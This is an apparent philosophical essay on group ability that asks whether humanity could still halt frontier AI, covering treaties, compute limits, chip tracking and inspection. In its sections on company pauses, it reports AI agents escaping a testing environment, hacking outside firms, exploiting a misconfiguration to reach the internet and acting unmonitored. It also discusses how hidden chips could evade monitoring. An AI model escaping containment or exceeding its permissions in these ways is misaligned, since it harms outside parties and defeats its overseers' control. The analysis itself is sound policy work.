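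This solution works only where the first step is fairly safe. A guard who offers to help kill Caligula may be speaking to an informer. He may be able to begin with something less dangerous, such as a remark about the emperor's cruelty that he could pass off as a joke. But if even that remark would get him killed, he can hardly have an unconditional duty to make it.

One person's action may also fail to persuade anyone else. Suppose a landslide has blocked the only road to a village, and the 100 residents could clear it together. One resident will dig whatever the others do, a second will dig once one person is digging, a third once two are, and so on up to the last, who will dig only once the other 99 are. If the first resident starts, everyone eventually digs. If she has moved away, the remaining 99 stay at home, even though they are as willing to dig as before.

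Now suppose that she is there, but the second resident wants to see two people digging before he joins. She will dig alone, because everyone else is also waiting for at least two. But if she persuades him to start when she does, the third resident will join them, and then everyone else will. So the smallest group that can start the process is sometimes a pair. Whether a larger group can organise itself depends on whether such a starting group exists, and the residents may not know that until somebody tries.

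### A collective that three people started

Doan describes a real group that began this way. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, residents of Algiers, a mainly Black neighbourhood, were short of basic supplies, and armed white vigilantes were threatening them. The organiser scott crow later recalled that neither the Red Cross nor the federal emergency agency was there to help. Malik Rahim, a resident and former Black Panther, phoned crow in Texas and asked for supplies and support. On 5 September, Rahim, crow and Sharon Johnson, another New Orleanian, founded the Common Ground Collective at Rahim's house.

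The collective had about 50 members within a week and grew to several hundred over the following months as volunteers arrived from across the country. They set up a distribution centre, open daily from seven in the morning until curfew, and turned a first-aid station in a mosque into a clinic, which was still running when Doan wrote. None of the volunteers had needed to wait for the whole neighbourhood to organise, because three people had created something the others could join.

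The case shows that people can build an organisation during an emergency when existing ones have failed them, and that a few people with the right skills and contacts can enable many more to act. It doesn't show that any three strangers could have done the same, because Rahim and crow were experienced organisers, and Doan stresses how much they drew on earlier movements, including the Panthers' free breakfasts and neighbourhood patrols. The account also relies largely on crow's own book.

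### The ability to make others able

Albertzart describes this kind of ability using the philosopher Barbara Vetter's notion of an iterated ability, which is an ability to bring about a further ability. For example, someone who can't recite Schiller's "Song of the Bell" may be able to learn it. A violin teacher has an iterated ability that concerns other people, because she can make a pupil able to play. The pupil may later teach someone else, and Vetter sets no limit on the length of such a chain.

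This is one way Albertzart makes sense of the claim that "we" can mitigate climate change. Some of us could turn the whole group into an agent that could do it. Unlike Pinkert's mediated ability, this doesn't require anyone to believe beforehand that the first step will succeed.

Iterated ability doesn't belong equally to everyone concerned. A violin teacher can teach a class of beginners, but they can't yet play. Likewise, if a few organisers can make a million people able to act, it is the organisers who have the iterated ability. "We can do it", said on behalf of the million, is then true at most in the sense that some of us can make the rest of us able to act.

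A teacher also needs willing pupils. However skilled she is, she can't teach the violin to a class that refuses to pick it up. Similarly, the organisers may be unable to organise a public that ignores them. But the public, like the ten directors at the lake, can't claim to be unable when it is only unwilling.

People who can take each step in a sequence can't always complete the whole sequence, either. Suppose that organising a group takes several steps, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. Five such steps will all succeed about 59 per cent of the time, and 20 will all succeed only about 12 per cent of the time. The people involved are able to take the next step at every stage, but completing all 20 would be something of a fluke. So to judge whether people can do something, we need to know how reliably the whole sequence leads to the result,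 not just whether each step would put them in a position to take the next.

### Able by when?

In everyday life, we often treat people as able to do something if they can become able to do it in time. If I am in London at breakfast, I can attend a meeting in Edinburgh this evening, although I first have to take a train. But if I speak no Finnish, I can't give a speech in Finnish this evening, because learning to do so would take me a few years.

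We can likewise say that a group is able now to bring about an outcome by a certain time if its members can now begin a series of steps that would robustly produce it by then, even if they can't produce it immediately. This fits the time-bound version of "ought implies can" that Albertzart takes from Vranas. I can have a duty at breakfast to be in Edinburgh by evening, and people who have not yet organised might have a duty to rescue someone within the next ten minutes.

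Suppose the swimmer can stay afloat for ten minutes, and the beachgoers need six to form a chain and reach her. They can save her if they start within the first four minutes. If they spend five minutes arguing about who should go first, they can no longer save her, so by "ought implies can" they no longer have an obligation to. But, like the man who dropped his key out of the window, they can still be blamed for what they did earlier. Someone who denies that the beachgoers had an obligation as a group can still blame each of them for failing to help organise a rescue while there was time.

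They may also have other duties now. On Schwenkenbecher's account, people who have no joint duty to solve a problem should either try to create the conditions that would make them jointly able to solve it or help in whatever other way they can, whichever looks more likely to succeed. At the fifth minute, that might mean calling the coastguard or looking for a boat.

In a larger group, the people who missed the chance to act may not be the ones who now face the consequences. Suppose that in 1990 the residents of a valley could easily have agreed not to build on its flood plain. They never met to discuss it, and by 2020 there are 300 houses there and half the residents are newcomers. Only the newcomers can truthfully say that they could not have prevented the building. And even in 2020 it may be too early for anyone to say that the residents can't clear the flood plain. They might still be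 able to organise themselves to buy the houses and pull them down, though this would cost more than agreeing not to build.

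## What is claimed when people say humanity can still halt frontier AI, and what would a halt require?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Companies train these systems by using specialised chips to perform an enormous number of calculations, which adjust the numbers, called weights, that determine how a system behaves. Some researchers think that the systems now expected could escape human control and even cause human extinction, and they often add that humanity can still halt development. The word "still" implies a deadline. But humanity has no procedure for making decisions, and people who make the claim usually mean a smaller group.

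### Halting, pausing, slowing and pacing

Here, a halt means that everyone able to train AI systems more capable than today's stops training them, for as long as the speaker specifies. A pause is temporary, and a company can pause alone. People who only want to slow AI development accept that more capable systems will keep arriving, but want them to arrive later.

"Pacing" became a popular word in the summer of 2026. The most explicit definition is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to align each model, which means making it reliably do what its developers intend, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Pacing is therefore a kind of slowing in which progress waits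 for safety work.

Journalists don't always distinguish between these words. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its latest models, but it intended to resume, and no other company had stopped. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) still called this a decision "to halt development".

### Who thinks that a halt is possible?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that artificial superintelligence would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with techniques like today's. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their colleagues at the institute, Scher, Abecassis and others (2025), drafted a treaty to prevent this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation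 of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year stop might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short.

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be "technically sufficient" if governments implemented it today. Someone could accept this claim and still doubt that governments can adopt the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. But they expect that leaders who understood the risks would act, and that a coalition of the two countries could then bring in nearly every other state or suppress dangerous development elsewhere. They warn that a halt gets harder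 with delay, because chips spread, governments may build secret facilities and developers learn to do more with less computing power, but they don't name a date after which it will be too late.

Other people demand a ban without explicitly claiming that anyone can impose it. Scher and colleagues mention a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such demands presuppose that someone can meet them. For the bill, that would be Congress, which can bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

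The employees who signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026 made a more modest request. They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi, counts 1,224 signatures and reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter. The signers imply that nobody has adequate tools yet but that an international effort could produce them. In Vetter's terms, they ascribe an iterated ability to governments and companies, meaning the ability to become able to slow down later.

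Amodei is more specific about who can do what. In September he proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed itself to doing so.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
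- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment. He also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. So on his view slowing down is somewhat urgent, though he never asks anyone to stop.

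### Who thinks that a halt is impossible?

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The benefits and the prospect of safety are reasons not to want a stop, but they don't affect whether one is possible. The point about authoritarian states is closer to a reason for thinking a stop infeasible, but it concerns a stop that some countries don't join.

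thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the remark in this way, as being about a pause by Anthropic or by the United States that China doesn't join. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Amodei also can't mean that Anthropic is unable to stop its own work, because he adds in the same sentence that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

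In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also described humanity as entering a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He was calling for intervention to prevent disaster, so he considers the passage inevitable but thinks a bad end to it can be avoided.

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, has given a different reason for carrying on. According to Scher and colleagues, he has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes superintelligence would arrive even without him. Even if he is right that one developer can't prevent it by withdrawing, a halt by everyone could still be possible, just as ten directors at the lake can save the fish although one can't.

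### The parts of a halt

Scher and colleagues describe in some detail what the various people involved in a halt would have to do:

| Part of the halt | Who would have to do it | What the draft agreement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping large training runs | AI developers | No training run above 10²⁴ operations |
| Setting and enforcing the limit | Governments, led by the United States and China | Approval and monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and pressure on states that don't join |
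| Controlling computing power | Chip makers and data-centre owners | Tracking of new chips, and a move of existing ones into monitored facilities |
| Checking compliance | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Physical access to chips, interviews with researchers, programmes for whistleblowers |
| Stopping research that would get round the limit | Researchers and their employers | A ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify |

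An "operation" is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run. They would have made illegal both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because they think setting them too high would be far worse than setting them too low. People could still use existing models, and developers could build narrow systems for purposes such as driving cars.

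### How many developers would have to stop?

Only a handful of companies train frontier systems. The employees who signed the July letter came mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, he wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

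Scher and colleagues made similar estimates a year earlier. They thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, developers in some other country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that it is hard to say how useful these delays would be, because nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. But a halt that left out any capable developer would only postpone further development, so they insist that it must extend to all countries.

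### Who controls the chips?

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and these chips are expensive and come from a highly concentrated supply chain. This makes computing power easier to control than most of what goes into AI research. The draft agreement would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025.

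This rule would make it slow to train a large model in secret, but not a medium-sized one. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is generous for an H100, a hidden cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations. It would take only about a week to reach 10²², the point at which a run requires approval.

Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones. Scher and colleagues think governments must find the old ones too, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they become a small share of the total. They don't expect owners to register all their chips voluntarily, and they think the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding some. They propose locating chips through sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence work and surprise inspections. They also think large secret state facilities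 probably don't exist yet.

The United States has the most leverage over supply. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in its ability to produce frontier chips in quantity, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). On 19 November a new US rule further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to close loopholes that Chinese companies had used to evade earlier restrictions. Export controls can therefore be evaded. Their purpose also differs from that of a halt, because they are meant to hold back one competitor while American companies carry on.

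### Could inspectors tell whether anyone was cheating?

Chips that train new models can also run existing ones (inference). Since the draft agreement restricts training but allows much inference, inspectors would have to distinguish between the two. Scher and colleagues think reliable checks would at first require continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later make the checks less intrusive, but someone has to develop them first. Remote attestation, in which a chip reports on its own activity from a distance, is also at an early stage. If inspectors didn't know where the chips were, owners could probably evade it, for example by declining to update the chips' software.

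People may be easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to ban. Interviews and tip-offs could therefore cover much of the field, though Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse this surveillance.

Some evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. In October 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review at OpenAI. They had found several new weaknesses in its internal system, including one that AI agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Amodei writes that Anthropic has also begun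 working with embedded evaluators. thezvi complains that neither company has given evaluators as much access as employees have, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Outsiders can find serious problems when a company gives them access. Verifying an international halt would be much harder, because inspectors would need access to the facilities of rival states, which have stronger reasons for secrecy than OpenAI does.

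Inspection also can't stop a state that openly breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely first on diplomacy and sanctions, and then on whatever other means states have to disrupt the work. Their agreement leaves existing chips in place, so a state that withdrew might be able to start a large training run quickly. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the greater risk so that people can keep using today's AI.

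### Why the task changes with time

The number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability has been falling about threefold each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If *C* is the number needed today, the number needed after *n* years is:

*C* / 3ⁿ

A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. A few months later it would fall below 10²², and under the draft agreement nobody would have to report it. The same trend would allow a single chip to do the work of 16 in about two and a half years. If the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those computers.

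This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips, though they say they don't like the idea. They also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery, or a method of building AI that needs far less computing power than current ones, could undermine the agreement with little warning.

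A separate difficulty is that a halt to training would not remove existing models. Anyone can download and run the weights of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and every copy would remain after a halt. If someone had trained a dangerous model before the halt began, governments would have to control inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive. President Xi Jinping of China has urged countries to use open models and has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS states, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

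### Companies that have stopped for a while

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

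OpenAI paused again in September after one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also been reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It announced the pause on 25 September, saying it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. The company then set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and blocked internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement. The Straits Times dates OpenAI's disclosure of this to 23 October.

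Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve security and alignment, and Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic has suspended general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. The company also now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work.

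The delay didn't stop other releases. Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

These cases show that a developer can stop its own training, at least for days or weeks, when its managers decide to. None of them involved two developers stopping by agreement.

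The heads of the companies have expressed some willingness to slow down together. Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too, and that Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Amodei, like some of the directors at the lake, is conditionally willing. He says a slowdown must not allow China to overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

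### What governments are prepared to do

The US government could restrict training by law, but President Donald Trump has refused to. Condon reports that in September he said the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and would stay ahead. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it. "SI" stands for superintelligence, but Trump uses it to mean AI in general, which is much broader than the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. In the same speech, according to The Daily Jagran, he said people had to be careful with the technology because it had "some bad elements".

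His administration has supported some oversight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, calls for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. But a company could follow these steps and still train larger models as fast as it liked.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes AI legislation in Congress as largely stalled but thinks this could change in January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. Their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may oppose it. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the bill to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, and to let companies advance their models further only after meeting safety thresholds. Common Dreams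 adds that the government would have authority to block models that failed independent tests. Amodei does not propose using that authority to stop development altogether.

In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits", which the White House calls the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, neither of which mentions a limit on training. Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

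At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which is the most definite commitment anyone has reported. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

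Chinese commentators have been suspicious of American proposals to slow down. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance. The plan gave some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips from it.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their treaty all at once. They propose starting, as states often have in arms control, with measures that build confidence and transparency, such as a channel for reporting incidents. Inspections and restrictions on training would follow as political will grows, but neither government has said it is willing to accept them.

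## Is the claim that humanity could still halt frontier AI true, false or ill-formed?

Someone who believes that humanity could still halt frontier AI may reply that the American and Chinese governments *could* accept inspections and limits on training, though neither has said it would. Whether this reply is good enough depends on whose ability the claim is about. "Humanity" may mean everyone alive, the few organisations that matter, or only one of those organisations.

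No philosopher seems to have applied the rival accounts of joint ability to this claim, so the verdicts below go beyond what proponents of those accounts have written. Two papers come close. In *The future of AI in our hands?*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) use "ought implies can" to ask how much responsibility individuals have for guiding AI development. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred ask how people could bring about a lasting ban on frontier research, but they treat the "AI safety community" as roughly a single agent that follows its strategy almost perfectly, and so set aside the problem of how separate people act together.

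### Three sentences in place of one

Suppose that the halt has to begin within a year and last for five. The claim could then mean any of the following:

1. All human beings together could halt frontier AI.
2. The governments and firms that control frontier training could halt it together.
3. One of those governments or firms could halt it alone.

In coalition logic, and on Collins's analysis, the third sentence implies the second and the second implies the first, because the extra members can keep out of the way. But this doesn't hold if a group's ability requires its members to share a goal or to have beliefs about their own parts. For example, two governments could have a plan that most people have never heard of.

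The table gives the question that would decide each case, and the answer that the evidence supports.

| What the account requires | All human beings | The governments and firms in control | One of them alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that work whatever outsiders do (Pauly) | Is there any combination of human choices in which nobody trains a more capable system? Yes. | Could outsiders train one despite everything the controllers did? Probably not soon, but five years is uncertain. | Could the others carry on regardless? Yes, if it is a firm. Nobody has shown that a government could prevent them. |
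| Parts in a pattern that robustly secures the halt (Collins) | Would training stop in nearly all circumstances if everyone did their part? Yes. | Would their controls usually contain outsiders? Uncertain, because nobody knows how many chips are hidden. | Would its actions reliably stop the others? No for a firm, uncertain for a government. |
| One salient pattern and matching beliefs (Pinkert) | Does one plan stand out to everyone who has a part in it? No. | Does one plan stand out to them? Not yet, because they have several rival proposals. | Does it know of steps that would stop the others? There is no evidence that it does. |
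| A capacity to combine the parts on purpose (Schwenkenbecher) | Can people reach one another and agree on their parts? Only "in principle". | Can they negotiate? Yes, although firms face legal obstacles. | Does not apply, because there is nobody to combine with. |
| Joint action by identified agents (Albertzart) | Do they have a shared goal and know of one another's intentions? No. | Can they act jointly, and are they willing to? They can make agreements, but they have not shown that they are willing to make this one. | Does not apply to a single agent. |
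| Incentives that would move people who already know their parts (Stemplowska) | Would some conceivable reward get everyone able to train to refrain? Probably, because refraining takes little knowledge. | Do they know how to check on one another and on outsiders? Only partly, because some of the tools don't exist yet. | Would any reward enable it to stop the others? No for a firm, uncertain for a government. |

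Secret training runs matter more in the second column than in the first. If the group includes everyone, anyone who trains in secret is a member who has failed to do his part, which doesn't show that the pattern was unreliable. If the group includes only the governments and firms in control, a secret run by an outsider is one of the circumstances their pattern has to withstand.

### The case for "true"

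A halt is easier in one respect than most things people say humanity could do, because it consists largely of not doing something. To end world poverty, people would have to move money, food and skills to where they are needed. Frontier training continues only as long as companies keep buying chips, paying researchers and running data centres. A company's managers can stop a training run, as OpenAI's did for six days. Developers can also all stop at once, whereas a bank's depositors can't all withdraw their savings at once. The forum post *What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes a minority of campaigners who ask this question while most people assume that somebody will build AGI (artificial general intelligence) whatever the risk.

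The first sentence is therefore true if ability requires only that people can each do their part and that the parts would together produce the result. But by the same reasoning, humanity could end murder tonight, since each of us can refrain from killing anyone and there would be no murders if we all did. Ability in this sense does have limits, since humanity couldn't end earthquakes by refraining from anything. But knowing that humanity could end murder doesn't help the police prevent it, and someone who thinks a halt is hopeless can accept the first sentence without changing her mind.

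The second sentence makes a more informative claim, about a fairly small number of organisations, most of which can make decisions and talk to one another. In 2024 TIME's *How to Hit Pause on AI Before It's Too Late* argued that a pause might be easier than some people claimed, because only a small number of large companies are involved. Albertzart notes that group agents, such as the European Union and the coalition that fought the Gulf War of 1990–1991, may be able to act jointly even when their individual members can't. On her account, states could therefore be jointly able to halt AI, provided that they are willing. Their task would be harder than the Gulf War coalition's in one way, because a training run is much harder to detect than an army in the desert.

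Whether the controllers could keep the halt going depends on how much computing power is out of their reach. Suppose that outsiders have enough hidden chips to perform, in a year, a fraction *f* of the operations that it now takes to train a model slightly better than today's best. If the number of operations needed keeps falling threefold each year, the outsiders will be able to train such a model after *n* years, where:

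3ⁿ × *f* = 1, so *n* = log(1/*f*) / log 3

A five-year halt fails if *f* is 1 per cent, because *n* is then about 4.2 years, but it holds if *f* is 0.1 per cent, which makes *n* about 6.3 years. A ban on research might also slow the fall in the number of operations. If the number fell only 1.5-fold each year, outsiders with 1 per cent would need more than eleven years. The second sentence could therefore be true of a five-year halt and false of a twenty-year one, even if the same governments and firms did everything they could in both cases.

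The third sentence is false of any firm, because its rivals would continue. It is harder to assess for the United States, which has the most influence over the supply of chips. But some chips get past export controls, and Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up quickly if the United States paused alone. The United States might try to stop Chinese training by force, but nobody has shown that this would work, and people who say that humanity can still halt AI don't usually mean that one country could start a war to do it.

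### The case for "false"

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The philosopher Tim Juvshik objected to such a letter because there was no mechanism to enforce a pause. He thinks that good intentions won't be enough and that AI research is a free-rider problem, in which everyone in a group would benefit if they all did something, but each would benefit from not doing it.

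A critic can use this to argue that developers can't stop, not just to predict that they won't. The four removal men can see one another bend down and take hold of the piano, but the governments and firms that control frontier training have no shared plan, little assurance about one another and no adequate way to check. A government that would gladly halt if its rival did may be unable to find out whether its rival has halted, because nobody has invented the inspection tool it would need.

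Some invented numbers help to show how much checking would be needed. Suppose that a government values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Its rival halts | Its rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **It halts** | 10 | 0 |
| **It carries on** | 12 | 4 |

If the rival sees things the same way, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both governments have reason to carry on.

Now suppose that they agree to halt, that inspectors would catch a cheat with probability *q*, and that the penalty for cheating on a rival who has halted is worth 6 points. Cheating would then be worth 12 − 6*q* on average, which is less than 10 if *q* is greater than one third. So the inspections don't have to be perfect. But they don't remove the need for trust, either. If *q* is 0.5, cheating is worth 9. Let *p* be the probability that the rival halts, and assume that there is no penalty if both carry on. The government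 does better by halting only if:

10*p* > 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

This means *p* must be greater than 0.8. Without inspections and penalties like these, reassuring the two governments about each other's intentions would not be enough, because each would still gain by cheating.

An attempt to halt AI could also make a halt harder. Philosophers call something a "fink" if it removes a power just when someone is about to use it. For example, a safety device might remove a live wire's power to shock by cutting off the current whenever anyone touches it. Collins thinks finks are a serious problem for analyses that define a group's ability by what would happen under some condition, such as the group trying. News of an approaching halt might have a similar effect if developers rushed to finish larger models or moved their chips out of reach. On her own analysis, this wouldn't remove humanity's ability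 to halt AI, since those developers would not be doing their parts. But it would matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to announce a halt.

A defender of "true" can reply that the critic treats several kinds of failure as one. A government that would carry on even if it were certain that its rival had stopped is unwilling rather than unable, like a director who would keep her valve open whatever the other nine did. The lack of a shared plan may be a real obstacle today, but governments that can negotiate can agree on one. The lack of inspection tools is the strongest evidence of inability, but people may be able to develop them, in which case they have an iterated ability to halt AI later. The campaign page *Why we need a global AI moratorium* quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, on "ensuring that mankind has the ability to press the pause button".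 He seems to have had something like this in mind, an ability that people still have to secure.

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that job losses might give people the will to stop. They prefer this to using AI accidents to win support for a ban, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested, because an accident may be too small to alarm anyone or too large to recover from, and there may be no warning at all. If automation came fast enough, workers in many countries might see it as a shared crisis, and unions could press their governments to adopt and enforce a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that allowing such harm is ethically dubious and could produce an authoritarian backlash, which would make international cooperation harder.

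They also consider the objection that dangerous systems might arrive before the job losses. They answer that investors will not pay for larger models until they see profitable products, so widespread automation may well come first. Even if they are right, unemployment would supply only a motive. On Stemplowska's account, it could show that governments had been unwilling to halt AI, but it would not give them a way to inspect secret data centres.

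Whether people can develop the tools in time depends partly on whether they wait for an agreement first. Suppose an agreement takes three years to negotiate, the tools take three years to develop, and training becomes too cheap to monitor in five years. If governments start on both now, they will be ready in three years. If they wait for an agreement before paying for the tools, they will need six, which is too long. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows why someone can accept that a verified halt is impossible today and still think humanity has not lost its chance. It also gives governments a reason to develop the tools even if they doubt they will ever want a halt.

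### The case for "ill-formed"

Some sentences seem to be ill-formed rather than true or false. "Tuesday can swim" is an example, because a day is not the kind of thing that swims or fails to swim. A critic may say the same about "humanity can halt frontier AI". To halt something is to act, and whoever acts must be able to try and to decide, but eight billion people have no common procedure for doing either. A speaker who means certain governments should name them, and one who means only that a halt is possible should say so without implying that somebody has the power to bring it about.

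"Human beings could halt frontier AI" has a plural subject, just like "the students surrounded the building", so this objection can't be only about grammar. The critic objects to the verb. But we understand "the mob stormed the Capitol", although the mob had no procedure for making decisions. Even Albertzart, who denies that large unorganised groups have joint abilities, doesn't dismiss talk of what "we" can do as nonsense.

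The objection that the claim is ill-formed also undermines sceptics who say a halt is impossible. If "humanity can halt frontier AI" is ill-formed in the way that "Tuesday can swim" is, then so is "humanity can't halt frontier AI" when it ascribes an inability to humanity. A sceptic can't use the second sentence to refute the first without accepting that both make sense.

More plausibly, the sentence is incomplete. "Jane is tall enough" doesn't tell us much until we know what she has to be tall enough for. Likewise, we can't assess the claim about AI until we know who has to stop, for how long, by when and which facts to hold fixed. Suppose two people both know that the American president opposes a halt. One holds the president's opposition fixed and says humanity can't halt AI. The other doesn't, and says it can. Their sentences don't contradict each other, although the speakers may think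 they do. Context sometimes supplies the missing details, as when a campaigner makes the claim while handing a senator a draft treaty, but a slogan on a placard usually omits them.

### Whom does "it cannot be stopped" excuse?

People who think AI is inevitable often imply that there is no point in asking anyone to stop it. In Discover's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls this argument misleading. He sees it as the latest form of technological determinism, the belief that an innovation becomes unstoppable once people start working on it. If the belief were true, "ought implies can" would mean that no one has a duty to stop any innovation once work on it has begun.

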